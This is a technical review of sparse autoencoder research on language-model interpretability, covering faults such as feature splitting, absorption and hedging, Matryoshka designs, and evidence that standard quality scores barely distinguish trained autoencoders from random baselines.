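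Researchers could also start with a small model such as Pythia-70M, which can run on an ordinary laptop. Cunningham and colleagues released their code, and one of their paper's lead authors was affiliated with MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety research. The Conjecture replication included its own code because the original code was proprietary. A post called *Explaining “Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders”* presented the problem as a game in which one player chooses three directions and gives the other player points that each combine two of them. The other player has to work out the directions.

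Anthropic's 2023 paper came with a browser that displayed the text on which each latent fired, so readers could judge the labels for themselves. Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the core results on another one-layer model and released two trained autoencoders, training code and a tutorial. He also found that more than half of his latents fired very rarely, and that almost all of these shared the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret. Joseph Bloom then released autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, so other researchers did not have to train their own.

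The largest public release was Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), in which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders for the company's open Gemma 2 models. The autoencoders had dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million latents and covered every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, and some layers of the 27-billion one. The researchers mainly reported standard measures such as reconstruction quality, because they wanted to give others something to study. The release let students study a latent in a capable model without training anything, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, hosted a demonstration.

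In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues listed follow-up work on vision models, on attention layers (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens) and on Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The list included a report that sparse autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 expected features of the Othello board. By 2026, a survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues also covered papers on document search, removing knowledge from models, and language-specific features. These lists show how widely the method spread, but without counts of papers they don't show how fast its use grew.

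### Reconstruction against sparsity

The method also gave researchers a way to compete. They could train one design at several sparsity settings and plot its reconstruction error against L0 as a curve. A new design counted as better if its curve showed lower error at the same L0. Researchers could make this comparison automatically and with little effort, without inspecting any latents.

Much of the early competition between designs was about reducing shrinkage, in which the sparsity penalty makes latent values too low. If a latent has a value of 0.9 when it should have 1, this alone gives a squared error of 0.01. Correcting the value removes that error and leaves L0 unchanged. A design that makes this correction therefore scores better, even though the same latents fire on the same tokens and their labels are no better than before.

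Researchers published several designs as improvements on this measure. The gated autoencoder, from Google DeepMind, computed whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported that TopK gave a better trade-off than ReLU and gated designs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues then reported that JumpReLU reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B at least as well as gated and TopK autoencoders at the same sparsity. BatchTopK improved on TopK at the end of 2024.

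Researchers relied on this trade-off partly because they had no better measure. Bricken and colleagues had tried measuring the total information in the autoencoder and its codes, hoping that the best dictionary would minimize it. But some autoencoders with hundreds of active latents per token scored better than sparser ones, and the scores did not generally track how readable the latents seemed. Instead, they read latents, checked how often the latents fired, measured reconstruction and ran tests on toy models.

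Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a guide. It fell roughly as a power law with compute, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by about the same proportion. This let them plan large training runs from small ones. They had also found that dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that the loss was the best guide. A different sparsity penalty had improved their proxy measures but made the latents less interpretable, for reasons they could not explain. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later regretted how much it had relied on such measures.

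### What the authors claimed in 2024

Templeton and colleagues claimed that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models, that these features can steer a model, and that some relate to deception, bias and dangerous content. They did not claim that a latent for deception meant the model was deceptive, and they pointed out that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

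Templeton and colleagues also didn't claim to have a complete dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were missing most often. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the training text was roughly one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that meant appearing about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents for the same chance. Larger dictionaries also divided concepts more finely, as when one latent for San Francisco became eleven. The team thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with existing methods would take much more compute than training the model had.

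OpenAI's results had a similar limit. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest autoencoder, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. The part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct therefore contributed a great deal to the model's performance.

The early papers offered less evidence on whether latents were better than simpler methods for practical work. Cunningham and colleagues compared latents with other unsupervised decompositions, and Bricken and colleagues compared them mainly with neurons. Templeton and colleagues did test directions made by subtracting activations, in a few case studies. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. But this was a weak test, because they built the directions from only the few examples they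 had used to identify a latent, and the method normally uses far more. They wrote that it remained to be seen whether the advantage of latents would matter in practice.

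## What faults appeared in the features they learned?

Researchers found that a latent could be easy to interpret and still be a poor unit for describing a model. Some latents miss cases that their labels cover, and others mix several features. Many change when a researcher retrains the autoencoder or enlarges its dictionary. Some of these faults look like engineering problems, but others arise because the wrong dictionary has a lower training loss than the right one, so better training would not remove them.

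### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues described splitting in 2023. One of their dictionaries had a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain text. A larger dictionary had three in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a similar case in a Gemma Scope autoencoder, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on those that start with a capital "L".

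To count splits, they trained classifiers on a growing number of latents. If adding a latent raised the classifier's accuracy score by more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, they counted that latent as part of a split. They did not think such splits were necessarily a problem, since the latents are easy to find and a researcher may want either the general property or the specific ones.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) were more concerned in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. If a latent for punctuation splits into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, the dictionary no longer has a latent for punctuation in general, although the model may use that property. Each of the specific directions still includes a punctuation component, but a researcher looking through the dictionary would not find punctuation listed.

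Feature splitting makes it hard to say how many features a model has, because the count depends on the size of the dictionary and the training loss does not determine a correct size.

### Feature absorption

Sometimes the general latent remains but stops firing on certain cases, because a more specific latent fires on them instead. Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption and studied it with a spelling task, where the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of another word. For each of the 26 letters, they trained a linear probe on the activation at that word and found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe.

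On this task, a latent has low precision if it often fires on words that begin with other letters, and low recall if it often fails to fire on words that begin with the right letter. Autoencoders with few active latents tended to have high precision and low recall, and those with many tended to have the reverse. None of the Gemma Scope autoencoders matched the probes.

Latent 6510 in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fired instead.

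The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0), about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation. When Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085 to zero, the model's preference for the letter S dropped far more than when they did the same to any other latent. They then removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction and repeated the test, and the large effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carried the information about the first letter.

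Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including ones they trained on the small models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only when the general latents are completely inactive and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. However, these rates cover only first-letter features, so they don't show how often absorption affects a concept such as deception.

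### Why absorption lowers the loss

A small calculation shows why training produces this result. Let *p* be the direction for "starts with S" and *c* the direction for "is the word short". Both have length one and they are at right angles. Feature *c* never occurs without *p*, so the activation is *p* on other S-words and *p* + *c* on "short". Two dictionaries can reconstruct both activations exactly:

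| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | *p* and *c* | *p* and (*p* + *c*)/√2 |
| Encoder rows | *p* and *c* | *p* − *c* and √2·*c* |
| Latent values on other S-words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Latent values on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | 2λ | about 1.41λ |

The values for the absorbing dictionary on "short" come from two dot products:

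$$(p - c)\cdot(p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0, \qquad \sqrt{2}\,c\cdot(p + c) = \sqrt{2}$$

The decoder then multiplies √2 by (*p* + *c*)/√2 and returns *p* + *c*. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so the absorbing dictionary has lower loss. If 10 of every 100 S-words are "short", the "S" latent now fires on only the other 90. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is still 100%, so a researcher who checked only the text on which it fires would see no mistakes.

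Training can also reach this dictionary gradually. Suppose the second decoder direction contains a share δ of *p*, between 0 and 1, and the first encoder row subtracts the same share of *c*. With decoder directions of length one, the total latent value on "short" is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to √2 at δ = 1, so every step towards absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues give a similar proof, in which the total falls from 2 to 1 because they let the second direction grow longer. The argument needs only two features and the standard loss, so researchers could have made it before training anything on a language model.

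Chanin and colleagues also observed absorption in TopK autoencoders. These have no sparsity penalty to lower, but they allow only *k* latents to be active at once, and absorption frees one of those places for another latent.

They also tested the argument on artificial data with four features and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, the autoencoder learned the absorbing dictionary. When the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone otherwise, absorption was partial. The general latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

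Absorption is a serious obstacle to finding one true set of features. In the artificial data, a true set existed, its features were sparse directions, and the autoencoder had exactly enough latents for them, but training still led to a different set. Absorption also makes an inactive latent hard to interpret because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the information may still be present.

### Feature hedging

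Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but small dictionaries have a different fault. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features, which they called hedging. Hedging comes from the reconstruction term of the loss, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity.

Take the same S-words, but suppose the dictionary has room for only one latent, which uses the same direction of length one for encoding and decoding. If this direction is exactly *p*, the reconstruction is perfect on 90 of the 100 words. On each "short" it leaves out *c*, for a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.1. If the direction instead tilts from *p* towards *c* by an angle θ, the average error is

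$$0.9\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

This is lowest, at about 0.089, at an angle of about 6 degrees. The best latent for "starts with S" therefore includes a little of "short". A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove it, because the latent already fires on every S-word and adding the "short" component never makes it fire more often.

Hedging also occurs when features are less strictly related. In the toy experiments, when two features were more likely to occur together, a single latent again mixed them, unless the penalty was high and the correlation low. When they were less likely to occur together, the latent for one took on a negative amount of the other. An autoencoder with one latent for each feature separated the features correctly in both cases.

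To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 new latents to each and continued training. For comparison, they trained a copy of each without the new latents for the same time. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift as it lost that part. They measured this shift and subtracted what they would expect from random directions. Hedging fell sharply as dictionaries widened from 128 latents to 65,536, but it did not reach zero in any autoencoder. In one example, a new latent fired on links to CSS stylesheets. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to stylesheets and other files.

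These tests covered only modest dictionaries and small models. Chanin and colleagues think that even the largest dictionaries have fewer latents than the model has features. This is plausible, given how many London boroughs were missing from Anthropic's largest dictionary. If they are right, some hedging remains at every practical size. Using a narrower dictionary to reduce absorption increases hedging, so no width of a standard autoencoder avoids both.

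### Latents that miss similar text

Absorption explains some of the cases a latent misses, but a latent can also be unreliable when no more specific latent has obviously taken its place. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured how often a latent fires on new text similar to the text that usually activates it. For each latent, a language model was given 15 short passages that activate it and asked to write 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new passages on which it fires. The method doesn't use a written description of the latent, so a bad description can't cause a low score.

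Of 10,000 latents sampled from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million, 2,061 passed the filters, and 1,347 of those had automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Among these high-scoring latents, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of them fired on at most a fifth.

Poor imitations by the language model are unlikely to explain most of the misses. Human judges compared 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the activating ones, compared with 83% when the passages being judged had activated the latent.

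Most latents scored well, but low sensitivity was more common in larger dictionaries. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The study excluded latents that fired too rarely to test and latents that needed a long context. These two groups made up 79% of the latents in the largest dictionaries, so the results mainly cover common and simple latents.

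Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased passages and checked which latents continued to fire in TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-2. For less common latents, sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as *k* rose from 32 to 128, while the width of the dictionary had little effect. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, had found that width did matter and that sensitivity rose with the number of active latents.

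The two studies differ in too many ways to say which pattern is more general. Huang and colleagues used much smaller dictionaries, trained on only 10 million tokens, and their test changes the wording of a passage while keeping its meaning. They also identified a likely mechanism, which is that a latent just above the cutoff in a TopK autoencoder can drop out after a small change in wording. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. Adding a training objective that kept latents near the cutoff above their closest competitors raised sensitivity by 8.83 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction.

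A latent with low sensitivity may still correspond to something real in the model, but its label is too broad. If a latent labelled "harmful requests" fires on half of all harmful requests, a researcher can learn only about that half from it.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

If a model has one true set of features and sparse autoencoders find it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

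Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the latents in two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize their average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model.

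Many of the latents found in only one autoencoder had good descriptions, though shared latents were easier to interpret on average. For example, one autoencoder had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it accurately predicted when it fired. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

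Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of unmatched latents. With nine, about 35% of the latents in a typical autoencoder still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Someone who combined all nine to get a complete list of features could therefore still expect a tenth to add new ones.

These figures depend on the autoencoder's design and training. Overlap was higher for ReLU autoencoders than for TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller ReLU dictionaries had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Longer training increased overlap, while more latents reduced it. Paulo and Belrose attributed the differences to the many local minima in the loss, which mean that training from different starting points can produce different solutions. They concluded that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of what the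 model uses.

### Latents that break down further

A larger autoencoder's dictionary might still approximate the true one better. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

They tested completeness by moving latents between autoencoders trained on GPT-2, which they called stitching. If adding a latent from a large dictionary to a small one reduces the reconstruction error, the latent adds information that the small dictionary lacked. If the error increases, the small dictionary already represented that information, and the combined version counts it twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. Latents with a similarity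 below 0.7 to everything in the small dictionary usually reduced the error.

By this measure, a dictionary of 1,536 latents contained 657 that a dictionary of 768 lacked. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The rest mostly represented the same information as the smaller dictionary's latents, but with fewer active at once. So small dictionaries are incomplete, as Anthropic had also found, but enlarging them also changes how they represent the information they already captured.

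Some of the redundant latents in the larger dictionary resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate how this could happen using an example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe a blue square with one latent for blue and one for square, so it needs six latents to cover all the colours and shapes. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one has to fire for a blue square. The incentive to have fewer latents fire is the same as in the earlier example of a third latent between two independent features.

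Researchers tested whether latents were atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents to describe the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, and used about four for each. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Absorption would produce the last of these parts, because it makes a specific latent take over the first-letter direction.

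The parts explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model descriptions of the parts of one latent and asked it which of five latents the parts came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The parts were similar to the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of about the same size as the meta-SAE, which suggests that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones already contain.

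The result is stronger evidence against the autoencoder than against the idea of atomic features. The decomposition left nearly half of the variance unexplained. A model could also have its own feature for Einstein whose direction happens to lie near those for science and Germany. That direction would decompose in the same way, even though the model represents Einstein as a single unit. Leask and colleagues said they were uncertain whether canonical units exist. They advised trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

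### Faults of the objective and faults of training

Absorption and the blue-square latents result from the training objective. The distorted dictionary has a lower loss than the faithful one, so more data or a better optimizer would only make training reach the distorted one more reliably. Hedging also lowers the loss, but only while the dictionary is too small, and nobody knows how large it would have to be. Splitting is harder to call an error, because a researcher may have good reasons to want either the broad feature or the narrower ones.

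Seed dependence looks more like a training problem, since longer training and a different activation function both reduce it. Part of the sensitivity problem also looks fixable, given how much Huang and colleagues gained by changing what happens near the cutoff. Settings also affect how many features an autoencoder recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with *k* set to 20 but only 23.4% with *k* set to 50.

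Even if better training made separate runs agree, the features could still be wrong. If every run learned the absorbing dictionary, they would all have the same "S" latent that does not fire on "short".

### Matryoshka autoencoders

To prevent absorption, researchers therefore had to change the objective. The best-known attempt is the Matryoshka autoencoder of Bussmann and colleagues, which they named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders the latents and trains several dictionaries at once, each containing the one before. With sizes *m*₁ < *m*₂ < … < *m*ₙ, the main loss is

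$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_i} \rVert_2^2$$

where the reconstruction for size *m*ᵢ uses only the first *m*ᵢ latents. The number of active latents is held down separately, for example with BatchTopK. The first few latents have to reconstruct every activation on their own, which favours general features, and later latents can add detail.

In the S-word example, suppose the innermost dictionary contains only the "S" latent. If that latent fires on "short", the inner reconstruction is *p* and the squared error is 1. If it doesn't fire, the inner reconstruction is zero and the squared error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on every "short". Even if a sparsity penalty applies to both the inner and the full dictionary, absorption reduces the penalty by only about 1.59λ, or 0.32 when λ is 0.2, so the faithful dictionary has the lower loss.

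Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka autoencoders on artificial data with a tree of general and specific features. A standard autoencoder turned off the general latents when the specific ones fired, while the Matryoshka version kept them on. They then found the same fault occurring naturally in a small model trained on children's stories. A standard dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, but in a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on the name "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka autoencoders had much less absorption than standard ones, and their latents overlapped less. They were also better at classification with a few latents and at removing a chosen concept. In larger dictionaries, their performance on such tasks often held steady or improved, while that of other designs got worse. However, their reconstruction was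 slightly worse, and they took somewhat longer to train.

Chanin and colleagues identified another drawback in their work on hedging. The inner dictionaries are narrow autoencoders, so they mix in correlated features as other narrow autoencoders do. In the S-word example, the innermost latent would again tilt towards "short". Absorption subtracts some of the specific feature from the general latent's encoder row, and hedging adds some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two effects cancel by giving the inner losses less weight. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, the autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly with a weight of 0.25.

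On Gemma 2 2B, they used five nested dictionaries and gave each one about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved several measures over both standard autoencoders and ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders, though one measure of concept removal was better with more weight on the inner dictionaries, for reasons they did not fully understand. They also showed that a single weight cannot always balance the two faults for every latent, because the right balance depends on how often the features occur together.

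Bussmann and colleagues took their results as a sign that simple changes in training could overcome faults that had seemed fundamental. The evidence supports this for absorption, but other faults have been more persistent. Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka latents also become less sensitive as dictionaries grow. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting does not guarantee that the same latents will appear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

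## Did the usual quality scores show that the features were real?

The usual scores did not show that the features were real. Researchers judged a sparse autoencoder by how well it reconstructed activations, how readable its latents were and how well the latents did on a few standard tests. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that autoencoders trained on random networks, or built partly from random directions, could score nearly as well as ordinary ones.

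### Four different claims

A feature can be "real" in several senses. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims:

- **Recoverability:** the autoencoder finds a structure that someone has specified, such as the known features of artificial data.
- **Semantic interpretability:** a description of a latent correctly predicts when it fires or what it does.
- **Mechanistic faithfulness:** an explanation identifies computations that the model itself uses.
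- **Behavioral utility:** the latents help with a stated task, such as classification or steering.

Any of these can hold without the others. Successful steering, for example, may look like proof that the model uses a direction, but Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from earlier work by Makelov and colleagues. In a simplified version, *c* and *r* are perpendicular directions of length one. The model stores a concept as +*c* or −*c*, but later layers ignore *c*. They do respond to *r*, which is normally zero. A researcher picks the direction *v* = (*c* + *r*)/√2 and copies the value along *v* from a run with −*c* into a run with +*c*:

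$$c + \big(v\cdot(-c) - v\cdot c\big)\,v \;=\; c - \sqrt{2}\,v \;=\; -r$$

The later layers receive −*r*, so the output changes. The direction correlates with the concept, but the unedited model never passed the concept along this route. Conversely, deleting a latent that the model does use may not change the output if another part of the model carries the same information.

### How automated scoring works

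Automated interpretability scores address only the second claim. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description of the latent. A language model then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe three versions of the second step in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the latent fires on a token. In detection, it predicts only whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it judges whether the latent fires on a highlighted token.

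Korznikov and colleagues used a form of detection. For each of 200 latents, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on up to 15 of the passages that activated the latent most strongly. It then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages activated the latent. Half of them did, and the other half were random passages that did not. The score is the share of passages it classified correctly, so random guessing would average 0.5.

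This test is lenient because random passages are easy to rule out. The latent labelled "harmful requests" in the earlier example fires on only half of such requests. If one in every hundred inactive passages contains a request that it missed, a judge who follows the label gets all 50 active passages right and, on average, 49.5 of the 50 inactive ones. The score is 0.995, although the label is wrong about half of all harmful requests. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask for hard negatives, inactive passages that closely resemble active ones.

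Paulo and Belrose also tested whether people can read latents without a description. They looked at five passages, four of which activated a latent, and tried to pick out the fifth. Over 56 latents from a small model, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same latents correlated with theirs at 0.85. Many latents are therefore readable to people, and a language model can stand in for a human judge reasonably well. But neither can tell from the passages whether the small model uses the latent.

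The way researchers average the scores can also mislead. They usually sample latents at random and give each one equal weight, however often it fires. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the DeepMind team whose post Marks had answered, recommended also reporting an average weighted by frequency:

$$\text{uniform} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} s_i, \qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

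Here *s*ᵢ is the score of latent *i* and *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens on which it fires. In a hypothetical dictionary of 10,000 latents, 9,900 score 0.9 and each fires on 0.2% of tokens, while the other 100 score 0.2 and each fires on 20%. The uniform average is 0.89. But about 20 of the 40 latents active on a typical token are unreadable, so the weighted average is only 0.55.

Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in real dictionaries. On activations from Gemma 2 9B, uniform averages showed no clear trend, but weighted averages showed that nearly all designs became less readable as L0 rose. Latents that fired more often tended to score lower. The extra penalty on frequent latents generally improved the weighted average of JumpReLU autoencoders. The team was unsure whether this was progress, since the penalty might have split each unreadable latent into several rarer ones that were just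 as unreadable.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

If a score measures what a model has learned, it should fall when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on each model and on several random versions of it. One random version was the model before training. Another replaced all the trained weights with random noise of the same mean and variance. As a control, they also gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of a token each time that token appeared.

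In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The control scored near chance, so the judge was not simply giving high scores to everything. On several other measures, including reconstruction quality, the trained and random models were also closer to each other than to the control. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. This fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that readability scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

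A random network can produce readable latents because it still processes real text. The same word enters it as the same vector each time, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for that word, and such a latent is very easy to describe. To see whether this was happening, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

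where *p*ₜ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token *t*. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

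The latents from trained and random models were therefore different, but the average readability score did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues first titled the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title faults the metrics, which is closer to what the experiment supports. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess models, where autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

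Adebayo and colleagues had applied the same kind of check in 2018 to saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. When they replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, some popular methods still produced similar maps. Such maps cannot explain what the classifier has learned, however convincing they look. The parallel with sparse autoencoders is only partial, because those maps hardly changed, whereas the latents in the tests by Heap and colleagues became simpler while their scores stayed high. The sparse autoencoder result therefore counts mainly against the scores, while the saliency result counts against particular explanation methods.

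### Good reconstruction without recovery

Korznikov and colleagues tested recoverability directly, using artificial activations with 100 dimensions. They drew 3,200 feature directions at random and made about 20 features active in each example. They then trained four designs of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data exactly. They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

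$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where *x̄* is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a value of 0 means that the autoencoder does no better than returning the average every time.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%.

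Almost all the features the autoencoders recovered were among the most common, which largely explains why their reconstruction looked so good. With the feature frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct much of the data while missing more than 90% of the features.

The task was hard. The activations had only 100 dimensions, while the expression from compressed sensing, *k* log(*N*/*k*), comes to about 101 for 20 active features out of 3,200. The margin was much larger in the earlier GPT-2 example. But TopK's near-perfect result when features were equally common shows that the data contained enough information to identify the directions, at least in that version. The failure also occurred in a separate benchmark with correlated features, where the three weaker designs explained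 77–89% of the variance but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.31–0.50.

TopK succeeded on artificial data, but on real activations from language models it was no easier to distinguish from a partly random autoencoder than the other designs were.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions on real activations, where nobody knows the true features. In the first, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest. In the second, they trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. In the third, they fixed the encoder directions and trained only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

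They tested these on sparse probing, using the single best latent for each concept, and on causal editing. In the editing test, a researcher might copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", hoping that the model will place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

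| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly fixed random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' summary, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the trained autoencoder, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The fixed decoder was the best baseline on probing but did much worse than the trained autoencoder on editing. The nearly fixed decoder matched the trained autoencoder on editing but fell behind on probing.

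The raw scores also make the gaps look smaller than they are. An edit that changes nothing should still score about 0.5 for causal editing, because it leaves every other fact intact. One handicapped autoencoder on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and classified at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. Both scores are close to 0.5, so the editing score was nearly uninformative on that layer. On the Gemma layer in the table, the fixed decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than making no edit.

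The nearly fixed decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Its minimum similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to about 37 degrees from where it started. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that these directions would almost never match a given feature exactly, but a partial match might be enough for good test scores. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

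Readability and probing scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Two of the three baselines had an encoder that could learn this freely, so the baseline with a fixed encoder is the strictest test of those scores. Its latents were clearly less readable, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7 for interpretability, but its probing score of 0.64 was still well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will match almost any concept by accident, and the probe uses the best one.

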